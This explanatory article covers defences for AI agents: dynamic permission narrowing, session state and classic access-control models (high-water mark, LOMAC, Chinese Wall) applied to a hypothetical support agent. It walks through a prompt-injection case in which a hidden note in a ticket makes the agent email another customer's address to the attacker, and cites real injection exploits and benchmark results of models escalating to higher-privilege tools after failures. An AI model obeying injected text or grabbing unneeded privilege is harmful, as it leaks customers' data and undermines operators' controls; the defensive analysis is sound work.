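# Narrowing an AI agent's permissions automatically after sensitive reads or many tool calls

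## Why an agent's permissions might change while it works

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task in ordinary language, then requests actions one at a time, receiving the result of each, until it signals that the task is finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a text file summarising what recent emails say about an event. The agent has to search the mailbox, fetch messages and write to local storage. It does each of these through a tool call, which is a request to an outside function. The model produces only the text of the request, and other software can carry it out or block it.

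A permission is an agent's right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the records in a customer database. To use it, the agent normally needs a credential, a token or key that the database accepts as proof. A single credential often carries many permissions. The component that allows or refuses each tool call is the enforcement point. It sits outside the model because, unlike ordinary access-control code, a model can be persuaded by text to break a rule.

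The standard advice on how much to permit is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 material for a computer security course). Their main reason was that granting fewer privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. If the system remembers the results of earlier checks to save time, it must update them whenever authority changes, which matters a good deal when permissions can change in the middle of a task.

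### A support agent and an attack on it

Suppose that a shop runs an agent to answer support tickets. The example is invented. The agent has five tools:

| Tool | What the call does | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Returns the text of a ticket | Untrusted: anyone can file a ticket |
| search_help_pages | Searches the shop's help pages | Public information |
| read_customer_record | Returns a customer's address and orders | Sensitive: disclosure would do harm |
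| send_email | Sends a message to any address | External: data can leave the shop |
| issue_refund | Pays money back to a customer | Changes state |

"Sensitive" and "untrusted" are separate properties. The first concerns who may learn the data, the second who could have written it.

The untrusted tickets are dangerous because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in data that the agent reads and may then follow. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything the model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into giving an embarrassing answer. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's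 problem, when the data at risk belongs to their own users.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three removes a step this kind of theft needs. The Agents Rule of Two uses the same observation to limit what one session may combine.

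With a fixed grant, the support agent keeps all five tools for as long as it runs. Suppose an attacker files a ticket about a late parcel. Further down the ticket, the attacker adds instructions, written like an internal note, to look up another customer by name and include her address and recent orders in the reply. When the agent calls read_ticket, the note enters its context, which is the text the model receives as input. The agent follows the note, calls read_customer_record for the other customer, and then calls send_email to send her details to the attacker.

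A check that considers one call at a time would allow every call in this example, because the agent's job is to read tickets, consult customer records and send replies, and this reply goes to the person who filed the ticket. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) makes the general point that the trifecta is a property of everything an agent holds at once, not of any single call.

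A stricter rule for read_customer_record that compares the record's owner with the ticket's author would stop this particular theft, but somebody has to foresee each such case. A rule about the combination requires checking only what kinds of data the agent has read and whether it can still send anything out.

Real systems have had the same weakness. Willison describes an exploit against GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools. That one server could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. He is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect such attacks, because a filter that catches 95% of them still fails by the standards of web security.

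Firmer instructions to the model do not solve the problem either. Google gives the example of a refund agent whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells it never to refund more than the order total. An injected instruction can bypass that rule, and a model update can change how the agent interprets it.

### Why one fixed grant fits badly

It is difficult to protect a general-purpose agent by giving it fewer permissions, because the permissions it needs change from task to task. Parkinson and colleagues work through the GitHub case. If the user connects a coding assistant with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools, and a token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented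 the attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

If an agent starts with narrow permissions and a person must approve each extension, the user has to review every request. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been reasonable, but a person who says yes that often is probably not examining each one closely, and an injected request would appear among the others.

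A broad grant might do little harm if agents used only the part they needed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios across eight domains such as databases and healthcare. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower and three with higher privilege, and every tool can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's reporting manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips validation. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark makes lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a higher-privilege tool while an adequate lower-privilege one remains untried.

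Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Because the rate varies so much between models, the headline figure is a poor estimate for any particular agent.

It also depends heavily on the injected errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tested three small models, but not the larger ones, on a version in which every tool worked the first time. In that version, the three models used a higher-privilege tool in only 6.1% to 12.9% of scenarios. With errors injected, the two Qwen models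 among them rose to 56.6% and 63.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9%.

Most of the behavior ToolPrivBench measures seems to be a reaction to things going wrong. This is somewhat reassuring about an agent's first choice, but less so about long tasks, where tools do fail. The risk of a given permission can therefore rise during a task even though the permission stays the same.

Parkinson and colleagues tried telling models which tools are powerful by adding a privilege class and a cost to each tool description. The labels alone mostly made models try the weaker tools first and then escalate anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. On the model that gained most, Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, though the model still used such a tool in 39.3% of scenarios. The researchers recommend showing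 models the privilege levels as a low-effort complement to enforcement outside the model.

### The four parts of the mechanism

If no single set of permissions suits a whole task, the enforcement point can change the permissions as the agent works. Doing this automatically requires four parts.

The first is session state, a record of what the agent has read and done during a session. A session is the span of work that shares one context. The record must be kept outside the model because an agent that has followed an injected instruction cannot reliably report what it has done. For the support agent, the record might list a ticket read, a customer record read, and six tool calls.

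A trigger is a rule that changes permissions when the session state meets a condition. It might fire once the agent has read both untrusted and sensitive data, or once it has made a set number of tool calls. If a support agent ordinarily needs five or six calls per ticket, a session with forty calls to read_customer_record suggests that someone is harvesting addresses or that the agent is stuck, but fixed permissions that allow the first call also allow the fortieth.

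The restriction is the set of permissions that the trigger removes. Withdrawing read_customer_record after the agent has read a record does not remove that record from the context, so it can still appear in any later message. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues end a session only when the context is discarded, and the session keeps the properties of what the agent has held even after the permission is withdrawn. In the attack above, the useful permission to withdraw is send_email. Withdrawing issue_refund as well would prevent the same ticket from being used to extract money.

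Restoration is the condition under which the agent regains the permission. For example, a staff member might approve the drafted email, or the system might discard the context and start afresh. Without such a condition, the agent gradually becomes useless as it loses permissions.

A trigger that fires during legitimate work is a false trigger, and in the support example one occurs almost at once. A customer asks where her order is. The agent reads the ticket, reads her record and emails the answer, using the same sequence of tools as in the attack. Removing send_email after both reads would stop the theft, but it would also stop much of the work the shop bought the agent to do. The agent could still handle tickets that need only the public help pages, so even this crude mechanism has some value. Whether a shop could accept it depends on how precisely the shop labels data and how easily it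 can restore permissions.

### Choosing permissions once, at the start

A simpler alternative is to fit the permissions to the task before the work begins. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan says that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need, and proposes a classifier that reads the task and narrows the set. The role still sets an upper limit, and a list of forbidden combinations also applies. Nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received. Noyan has built a dataset of 600 workplace tasks labelled with the permissions they require, but says this does not yet show how well the architecture performs.

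Choosing the support agent's permissions at the start would help with some tickets, such as one about opening hours, which needs neither customer records nor refunds. But the system has to read a ticket to learn what it is about, so an attacker's text in the ticket becomes an input to that choice. Even a perfect choice would leave the attack open, because an honest question about an order needs read_ticket, read_customer_record and send_email, which together make up the whole trifecta.

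An agent's task can also change while it works. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, and then to summarise the same issue. Only the first request needs write access to the comment box. They consider it secure to clear the context and choose permissions again, but the agent then loses what it had learned. They describe how to revise permissions safely while untrusted data remains in the context as an open research problem.

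The two approaches can be combined. A choice at the start can set the maximum permissions the agent may hold for the task, and triggers can then raise or lower its permissions within that limit.

### Who asks for permissions that adapt

The broadest call for adjusting permissions during a task comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents lists ten principles for managing risk, with least privilege first. Besides a minimal grant at deployment, this principle requires that the scope of an agent's capabilities fit its current task and context and adjust "as the task evolves", with explicit authorisation for any escalation. The report also recommends that developers check access before each tool runs and use rate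 limits to reveal attempts at escalation. The contributors describe their findings as exploratory. Their agreement is evidence that the idea has wide support among people who build and govern these systems, but it does not settle which events should change the scope.

Other calls for "dynamic" permissions often mean something closer to Noyan's proposal. Google wants an agent's powers "dynamically aligned" with its purpose and the user's tolerance for risk. The longer version that Willison quotes gives the example of an agent that cannot delete files when its task is creative writing, a limit that a system could set before the first tool call. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute come closer to describing a trigger. Their guidance, covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, includes a circuit breaker that suspends an agent when it violates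 a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

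## Access-control models that take past actions into account

Operating-system designers faced the support agent's problem decades before AI agents existed. A program that has read a secret file can copy it into a public one, and a program that has read a hostile file may do what the file's author wanted. From 1969, researchers built or proposed systems in which a program's past actions determine what it may do next. These systems include most of the triggers an agent's designer might want, and some ran long enough to show how such triggers fail.

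### Roles and attributes need a separate memory

A business that already controls what its staff can open probably does so by role or by attribute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises both models. Role-based control assigns permissions to roles, while attribute-based control evaluates attributes of the subject (the party making the request), the object, the action and the environment.

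A "support agent" role that carries all five permissions is a fixed grant. Roles do allow one kind of constraint on combinations, dynamic separation of duty, which forbids a user from having two conflicting roles active at once in a session. The shop could put read_customer_record in one role and send_email in another, and declare that the two roles conflict. An agent following the injected note would then activate the records role, read the victim's address, drop that role, activate the mail role and send the address out. It never has both roles active, so it obeys the constraint, but the address stays in its context after it drops the records role.

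The lasting session history that Parkinson and colleagues propose would close this loophole. Only the component that issues credentials can open a session, and it does so when an owner starts a task, so the agent cannot clear its history by asking for a new session. When the main agent delegates work to sub-agents, they inherit its history. The history lists the permissions an agent has held, so an agent with read_customer_record counts as exposed to sensitive data even if it never calls the tool. The issuer can therefore keep the history without monitoring each call, but the constraint takes effect earlier than it would if the history recorded actual reads.

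Attribute-based access control can express the desired rule directly: permit send_email only if the attribute customer_record_read is false. But it doesn't set that attribute itself. Another component has to detect the successful read and store the new value where the agent cannot change it, before the next permission check. Surapani and colleagues include session context and the provenance of data among the inputs to each tool-call decision. Even so, in their review of 89 sources, they identify two main unresolved gaps, one of which is limiting aggregation, or what an agent can build up through individually permitted calls.

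*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a design method for finding permissions that look harmless one by one but create a risk when several agents hold them. The method can help a designer decide where a trigger is needed, but it does not give the enforcement point a record of what a particular session has already done.

### A common notation

The history-dependent models all fit one description with three parts:

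- *q* is the session state.
- *allowed(q)* is the set of actions that the enforcement point permits in state *q*.
- *next(q, a)* is the state that follows action *a*.

When the agent requests *a*, the enforcement point checks whether *a* is in *allowed(q)*. If it is, the tool runs and the state becomes *next(q, a)*. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal and, in most of the models, the state doesn't change. Plain role-based control is the special case where *next(q, a) = q* for every action. The other models differ in what *q* contains and in whether *allowed(q)* can grow again after shrinking.

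### The high-water mark

*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes the oldest of these models. ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system for classified government and military work on an IBM 360/50. At login, it gave each job, meaning all the programs one user was running, a fixed clearance equal to the lower of the user's and the terminal's. A user cleared for Top Secret who logged in at a Secret terminal therefore got a Secret job.

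ADEPT also keeps a running mark, *h*, which starts at the lowest level. Writing *c(f)* for the confidentiality level of file *f*, the rules are:

- State: *h*, the highest level among the files the job has opened.
- Update: when the job opens *f*, *h* becomes max(*h*, *c(f)*).
- Allowed: the job may open *f* if its clearance is at least *c(f)*.

A parallel record tracks compartments, and an installation can define up to 16 of them. Each update adds the file's compartments to those already recorded. A need-to-know list can narrow access further. Weissman compares the high-water mark to the ring in a bathtub that shows the highest level the water reached.

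In ADEPT, the mark *h* determines only the label on new files. The condition for opening a file does not depend on *h*, so the user loses no access as the mark rises. Suppose a job with Secret clearance opens a Confidential file and creates a report, which starts out as Confidential. If the job then opens a Secret file before closing the report, ADEPT reclassifies the report as Secret when the job closes it.

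This leaves a gap. An existing file keeps its old label, so a job that has just read a Secret file may still open an existing Unclassified file and write to it. To turn the mark into a trigger, a designer has to add a condition on writing:

- Allowed: the job may write to *f* only if *c(f)* ≥ *h*.

With that condition, every sensitive read removes all the less secret destinations. This stricter version is the one that matters for an agent, because its emails go to recipients whose systems will ignore any label the shop attaches.

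Weissman also reports that the mark rarely gives a file too low a classification, but often gives it too high a one when the job creates the file late, because by then the mark reflects everything the job has touched. Any later version has the same tendency. A support agent that works through a day's tickets in one session would have the same problem after its first customer record.

### The low-water mark and LOMAC

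Confidentiality labels don't protect against the injected note in the ticket, which is an integrity problem. Young's lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, list three integrity policies that Ken Biba proposed in 1977. The one that lasted, strict integrity, gives each subject a fixed level. If *i(s)* is the level of subject *s* and *i(o)* is the level of object *o*, then *s* may read *o* only if *i(s)* ≤ *i(o)*, and may write to *o* only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(s)*. A trusted support agent therefore could not open a ticket, because the ticket would have a lower integrity level than the agent.

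Biba's low-water mark policy allows the read and lowers the reader instead:

- State: *i*, the subject's current integrity level.
- Update: when the subject reads *o*, *i* becomes min(*i*, *i(o)*).
- Allowed: the subject may read anything, but may write to *o* only if *i(o)* ≤ *i*.

In one variant, called an audit policy in slides from Purdue University, a write lowers the object's level as well. This records contamination without preventing it, which might suit an agent's own notes, where a later reader can check the label.

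A working implementation followed in 2000, when Fraser presented LOMAC, an extension for the Linux kernel. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes how it works. The extension uses two levels, high for system programs and configuration files, and low for ordinary users' files and all network interfaces. A file's level never changes. A process starts at the level of the process that created it, and LOMAC demotes it to low as soon as it reads a low file or receives anything from the network. LOMAC never raises it again. A low process cannot modify high files or send signals to high processes, even if it runs as root, the Unix administrator account.

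Fraser writes that LOMAC "cannot distinguish" a program that has read low-integrity data and still works properly from one that the data has compromised, so it demotes both. A trigger that narrows an agent's permissions has the same limitation. The enforcement point can detect that the agent read an untrusted ticket, but not whether the model has begun to follow instructions in it.

Some programs have to read low-integrity data and write high-integrity files to do their job. The system log collects messages from every process, and a program that fetches network settings must write them to a protected file. LOMAC exempts a short list of "trusted" programs from demotion. The list includes the remote-login service, because otherwise nobody could administer the machine remotely. If an attacker compromises one of these programs while it runs at the high level, LOMAC offers no protection. An agent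 designer who exempts a tool after each false trigger will build up a similar list of exemptions.

LOMAC controls processes by intercepting their calls to the kernel, and two of its weaknesses have direct counterparts in agents. Early versions checked a file name and then let the kernel read it again, so a process could change the name in between. Fraser fixed this by copying the name once and using that copy for both steps. An enforcement point for tool calls should likewise pass on exactly the arguments it checked. In the 2001 version, a process could still map a file into memory and change it there without making any call that LOMAC intercepted. An agent can similarly get around a rule about send_email if it has a tool that runs arbitrary code and can reach the network.

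LOMAC slowed ordinary work only slightly. Compiling a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer, although a benchmark of starting new programs slowed by 16.4%. Fraser offers an anecdote about usability rather than a formal study. He reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it, and the scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, did not notice for 11 days. FreeBSD also implements the policy, and its manual page, *mac lomac.4* (2012), was still part of release 14.0. FreeBSD's version lets a program start at a lower level and keep the ability to raise it again, so lowering a program's level is less final than in Fraser's original.

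### Self-revocation

Demotion can remove access that a program is in the middle of using. In a message to the developers of a security-focused version of FreeBSD, Fraser (2000) says this happened often in early prototypes. While working at the high level, he would type a common command that lists the running processes and pipes the list into a second program, which displays it a page at a time. The listing program read some low-integrity system information, so LOMAC demoted it. The pipe was still at the high level, so LOMAC then blocked the listing program from writing to it. Although neither program had done anything wrong, the display program showed nothing useful.

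*Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) calls this self-revocation and explains why it does so much damage. Most applications cope when the system refuses to open a file, because their developers expected that to happen sometimes, but few are prepared for a refusal halfway through writing a file they have already opened. An unprepared application may crash or leave the output half written.

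Designers have tried three remedies. Fraser treated all the processes in a pipeline as one subject, so that a low read by any of them demoted them all, and assigned no level to the pipe between them. This worked for commands typed at a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs. Agent designers similarly need to decide which agents belong to the same session. If a main agent and its sub-agents exchange text freely, keeping a separate state for each will either break their communication or miss what passes between them.

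A second approach fully revokes access before the read. On the Linux kernel mailing list, Kylie (2006) gives the example of a process that is writing to a user's file when it asks to read an untrusted one. The system first revokes write access to all user-level files, including any already open, and then allows the read. This was part of SLIM, a proposed Linux module that combined a low-water mark for integrity with a high-water mark for secrecy. SLIM could not safely revoke every kind of access. According to a January 2007 message, *Re: mprotect abuse in slim*, it refused the read when it could not revoke access.

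Sze and colleagues made that refusal the general rule. Their system tracks data flow between processes to identify reads that would lead to self-revocation. It refuses to open the low-integrity file in those cases, so the failure comes at a point that applications can handle, according to the Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*. Sze and colleagues report an overhead of a few percentage points.

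Refusing early is harder with an agent. Suppose the support agent reads a ticket and a customer record, issues a refund, and then can't email the customer an explanation because the high-water mark has removed send_email. To prevent this by refusing the read, the enforcement point would have to detect that an email was still to come. An operating system can check its list of open files, but an agent has no equivalent list of commitments. Refusing the read may also lead the agent to try a more powerful tool, as many of the models in ToolPrivBench did after a weaker one failed.

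### The Chinese Wall

The two marks reduce everything a subject has read to a single level. A system that controls access for a consultant who works for competing companies needs a more detailed record, because two files can be equally confidential and still be wrong to combine. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) groups each company's files into a dataset and places competitors' datasets in the same conflict class.

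In an example with three companies, Bank A and Bank B share a conflict class because they compete, while an oil company has its own class. A new analyst may read any company's files. Once she has read Bank A's, she may keep reading them and may also read the oil company's, but she may no longer read Bank B's. Whichever bank's files she reads first determines which bank she loses access to, so nobody has to assign her to a bank in advance.

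Writing *d(o)* for the dataset that contains object *o*, the rules are:

- State: *D*, the set of datasets the subject has read.
- Update: when the subject reads *o*, add *d(o)* to *D*.
- Allowed reads: *o*, if *d(o)* is already in *D* or if nothing in *D* shares a conflict class with it.
- Allowed writes: *o*, if the subject may read it and *D* contains no dataset other than *d(o)*.

The condition on writing prevents one analyst from passing information to another who is barred from reading it. A second analyst may already have read the files of Bank B and the oil company, as the policy allows. If the first analyst could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's files, the second could read them there and would then know both banks' plans. The policy makes an exception for sanitised information, from which nobody can identify the company. Where the exception doesn't apply, the condition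 is severe, because an analyst who has read the files of both Bank A and the oil company can write to neither.

Fraser suspected that the Chinese Wall would have the same advantages he saw in the low-water mark, including that users never have to pick a role or a level. The Chinese Wall requires more preparation than the low-water mark, though, because someone must decide which datasets conflict.

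### Histories of requests

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes access control based on a program's past requests rather than on levels or datasets. It covers Java programs that users download and run without knowing much about who wrote them. Such programs were usually run in a sandbox, which denied them nearly everything, including many harmless actions.

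The Deeds system keeps a selective history of what each program has asked to do. One of its policies sorts programs by behaviour. A program that connects to remote sites looks like a browser, one that modifies the user's files looks like an editor, and one that starts other programs looks like a shell. Each kind of behaviour is acceptable alone, but once a program has shown one, Deeds refuses requests that belong to the others. A program can therefore read private files or connect to the network, but not both. In the common notation, *q* is the list of relevant past requests, and *allowed(q)* is what a policy, written in Java, computes from that list.

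This comes close to what a designer of agent triggers needs, since tool calls are requests too, but a separate history for each session fits agents better than one for each program. Deeds identifies a program by a hash of its code, on the reasonable assumption that the same code is the same program. A support agent has the same code and system prompt for every ticket, but the text it has read differs. If the shop kept one history for the whole agent, the first customer record it read would restrict it permanently.

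Whoever writes the policy also has to choose which requests to record. Omitting calls to search_help_pages shortens the history and probably loses nothing important, unless the search query can carry data to an outside server.

### Permissions that change during use

In the models described so far, the system checks a request, permits it and updates the state. *The UCON-ABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) also allows both the check and the update to happen at other times. ABC stands for the three things a decision can depend on: authorisations (rules about attributes), obligations (actions the subject must perform) and conditions (facts about the environment, such as the time of day).

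The model allows mutable attributes, which change when a resource is used. The update can come before, during or after the use. Decisions can also be continuous, meaning that the system keeps checking during access and ends it when the rule no longer holds. One of Park and Sandhu's examples limits a resource to ten simultaneous users. When an eleventh arrives, the system ends the access of whoever started earliest. A check made only when that user requested access would miss this change, because it results from someone else's later arrival.

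Counting tool calls is a simple case of a mutable attribute. The state is a number *n*, each call raises it to *n* + 1, and *allowed(q)* is empty once *n* reaches the threshold. A risk budget works the same way, except that each call adds its assigned risk instead of one. Unlike the water marks, usage control also has an obvious way to restore permissions, since another update could reduce *n* as time passes.

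Although most of an agent's tool calls finish within seconds, continuous checks matter for things that persist between calls, such as an open database connection, a large export, or a sub-agent still working with permissions it received earlier. If the session reads something sensitive while an export is running, a check that ran only at the start will not stop the export.

UCON-ABC can express nearly all of the other models, but because it is so general, the shop still has to decide which attributes to keep and what should update them.

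### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that models of this kind can enforce only safety properties if they rely on a monitor that watches the steps of a running program and halts it when the next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor does not analyse the program beforehand and has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances. A policy is a safety property if one can judge each run on its own and if every violation happens at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair it.

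One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "has not read" and "has read", and it halts the program if a send occurs in the second state. This is almost exactly the trigger that removes send_email from the support agent. Schneider calls such monitors security automata. All the models above can be written as security automata, provided that the monitor observes every relevant action and the program cannot tamper with the monitor's state.

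Adding a condition for restoring permissions does not stop a rule from being a safety property. For example, "No email after reading a customer record, unless a staff member has approved it in between" still qualifies because the monitor can detect the approval.

The shop might want every customer to eventually receive a reply, but the monitor cannot enforce this. The reply might always come later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. The shop could instead set a deadline of, say, two days. That is a safety property, but halting the agent when the deadline passes will not produce the reply.

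A more serious problem is that a monitor can't verify that an email reveals nothing about another customer's record. That would require comparing the email with the one the agent would have written had the record been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Water-mark models avoid this problem by blocking every email after a sensitive read, including emails the record did not influence, so some of their triggers are false. Better labels can reduce the number of false triggers. Systems that track labels inside the agent try to do this by following data more closely than a single mark for the whole session can.

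Schneider's monitor halts the program, whereas an agent's enforcement point usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors, which they call edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions or insert their own, and found that these can enforce some policies that halting cannot. An enforcement point that holds an email until a person has looked at it belongs to this more capable group, though it still has no access to the model's internals.

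### The support agent under three models

To apply the water marks to the support agent, the shop needs to label its tools. Suppose it uses two confidentiality levels, public and private, and two integrity levels, untrusted and trusted. Tickets are public and untrusted, though this is a simplification because customers often put personal details in them. Help pages are public and trusted, and customer records are private and trusted. An email goes to a public, untrusted destination. A refund changes the shop's accounts, which are private and trusted. The session starts with its confidentiality mark at public and its integrity mark at trusted.

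Under the high-water mark with the condition on writing, reading the attacker's ticket leaves the mark at public. Reading the victim's record raises it to private, so the enforcement point refuses the email and the theft fails. The enforcement point also refuses the email when an honest customer asks where her order is. If the attacker asks for a refund instead, nothing stops it, because the accounts are private and the rule allows writing to them.

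The low-water mark gives almost the opposite result. Reading the ticket lowers the session to untrusted, which blocks issue_refund and protects the accounts. It does not prevent the theft, since a low-integrity session may read anything and may write to a low-integrity destination. And because the agent begins each job by reading a ticket, it always loses issue_refund on its first call, which makes the permission useless unless there is some way to restore it.

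In the Chinese Wall model, each customer can be treated as a "company", with all customers in one conflict class. An email counts as a write to its recipient's dataset. If tickets belong to no dataset, the agent can still open the victim's record, because a first read is always allowed, but the write rule then blocks the email to the attacker. The shop can stop the theft one step earlier by counting each ticket as part of its author's dataset. Once the agent reads the attacker's ticket, it can't open any other customer's record, so it can't fetch the victim's address. The agent can still answer an honest customer's question, because the ticket, the record and the recipient all fall within her dataset.

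| Sequence of calls | High-water mark | Low-water mark | Chinese Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: attacker's ticket, victim's record, email to attacker | Refuses the email | Allows it | Refuses the record |
| Injected refund: attacker's ticket, refund to attacker | Allows it | Refuses the refund | Allows it |
| Honest question: ticket, own record, email | Refuses the email | Allows it | Allows it |
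| Honest refund: ticket, own record, refund, email | Allows the refund, refuses the email | Refuses the refund | Allows it |

The Chinese Wall works best here because its state records whose data the agent has read, while the marks record only how secret or trustworthy the data was. It would also stop an agent from harvesting addresses, since an agent that has read one customer's record cannot read another's. However, it depends on the shop identifying the customer correctly. If an attacker can file a ticket in the victim's name, the wall lets the agent read the victim's record, and the theft succeeds if the shop accepts the reply address on the ticket as the victim's own. The wall would also block some honest tickets that involve two customers, such as one about a gift that one person bought and another wants to return. Each ticket needs a fresh session, or the agent could serve only one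 customer.

The shop could also combine the two marks and remove send_email only when the session is both private and untrusted. This rule matches the lethal trifecta more closely than either mark does alone. It makes no difference for this agent, because every session contains a ticket and is therefore untrusted from the first call. If an agent sometimes worked from instructions written by staff, the combined rule would avoid removing send_email unnecessarily on those jobs.

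| Model | What the state records | Trigger it suits | Can permissions return? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | Roles active now | None without added state | Yes, by activating a role | Data stays in the context after the role has gone |
| Attribute-based control | Whatever another component stores as attributes | Any, once something supplies the attributes | Yes, if the attributes change back | An attribute is missing or out of date |
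| High-water mark | Highest confidentiality level read | Sensitive read removes outside destinations | Only through declassification or a new session | The mark rises early and blocks harmless output |
| Low-water mark | Lowest integrity level read | Untrusted read removes tools that change state | Never in LOMAC; in some cases in FreeBSD | Self-revocation |
| Chinese Wall | Datasets read | Read of one party's data removes access to its competitors' | Only in a new session | Legitimate work that involves two parties |
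| Deeds | Selected past requests | Forbidden sequences of calls | If the policy provides for it | The policy's author left out a request that mattered |
| UCON-ABC | Attributes that use can change | Counts, time limits and changes during a long operation | Yes, through a further update | Nobody specified the right updates |

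## Labelling data as sensitive or untrusted

The water marks and the Chinese Wall work only if every item the agent reads already has a label. A person or program has to assign those labels, and a trigger can be no more accurate than the labels are.

### Why one label is not enough

A confidentiality label limits where data may go. An integrity label limits what the data may influence. The support agent can meet all four combinations:

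| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A help page written by staff | A product review on the shop's website |
| **Sensitive** | A customer's order history | A ticket in which a customer gives her home address |

If the shop merged the two labels into a single "risk" level, the order history and the review might both be rated medium, although they require different restrictions. The agent should lose the ability to send data to strangers after reading the order history, the ability to pay refunds after reading the review, and both abilities after reading the ticket with the address.

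*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of labels in FIDES, a Microsoft research system that checks tool calls against the labels on the data involved. The paper also describes a more precise confidentiality label that lists the people who may read an item. If a customer's record lists the customer and the support staff, the enforcement point can allow an email to her and refuse the same email to anyone not listed. This gives much the same result as the Chinese Wall with one dataset per customer, and it depends just as heavily on the shop identifying people correctly.

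### Five ways to label data

Labelling data by source system takes the least work. For example, everything from the ticket system is untrusted, and everything from the customer database is sensitive. The organization makes one decision per system, and the enforcement point can apply it without looking at the content, so an attacker can't change a ticket's label by changing its wording.

Labelling data by its source goes wrong when one system holds several kinds of data. The shop may own its customer database, but the database also contains outsiders' text if staff paste customers' emails into the notes field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a real case involving ChatGPT's macOS app, which stored "Memories" about the user. An injected instruction in an untrusted document or website could write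 to this store, and the app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A rule that labelled the store as trusted because the app maintained it would have labelled the attacker's text as trusted too.

An email's sender is often a better basis for its label than the mailbox it is in. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and that a message's sender and recipients give a reasonable list of its permitted readers. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that authentication establishes only where a message came from, not that it is safe or correct. For example, a genuine customer can forward a hostile message.

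Many organisations already classify their documents, and the enforcement point can reuse those markings. This takes little work where the markings exist, but where they don't, people have to go through the archive. It misses unmarked documents, including those containing text copied from marked ones. Old markings also tend to err towards secrecy, as Weissman's high-water mark did, which produces false triggers. Most importantly, a confidentiality marking gives no information about integrity, since a PDF stamped "Confidential" may still have been written by an outside supplier.

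A third method labels each field in a structured result. An MCP tool can publish an output schema that lists the fields it returns and their types. The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a server that publishes a schema to return results that match it. The shop can therefore write a wrapper around read_customer_record that labels the address sensitive, the order status public and the notes untrusted. FIDES attaches labels in this way. A label on one part of a result applies to everything nested inside it, so a developer can start with one label for the whole result and add more specific labels later.

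Someone has to write these wrappers and update them when a schema changes. The wrappers also need to label plain text, because the MCP specification recommends that servers repeat structured data as text for older clients. If a wrapper labels only the structured fields, the same data still gets through unlabelled in the text copy.

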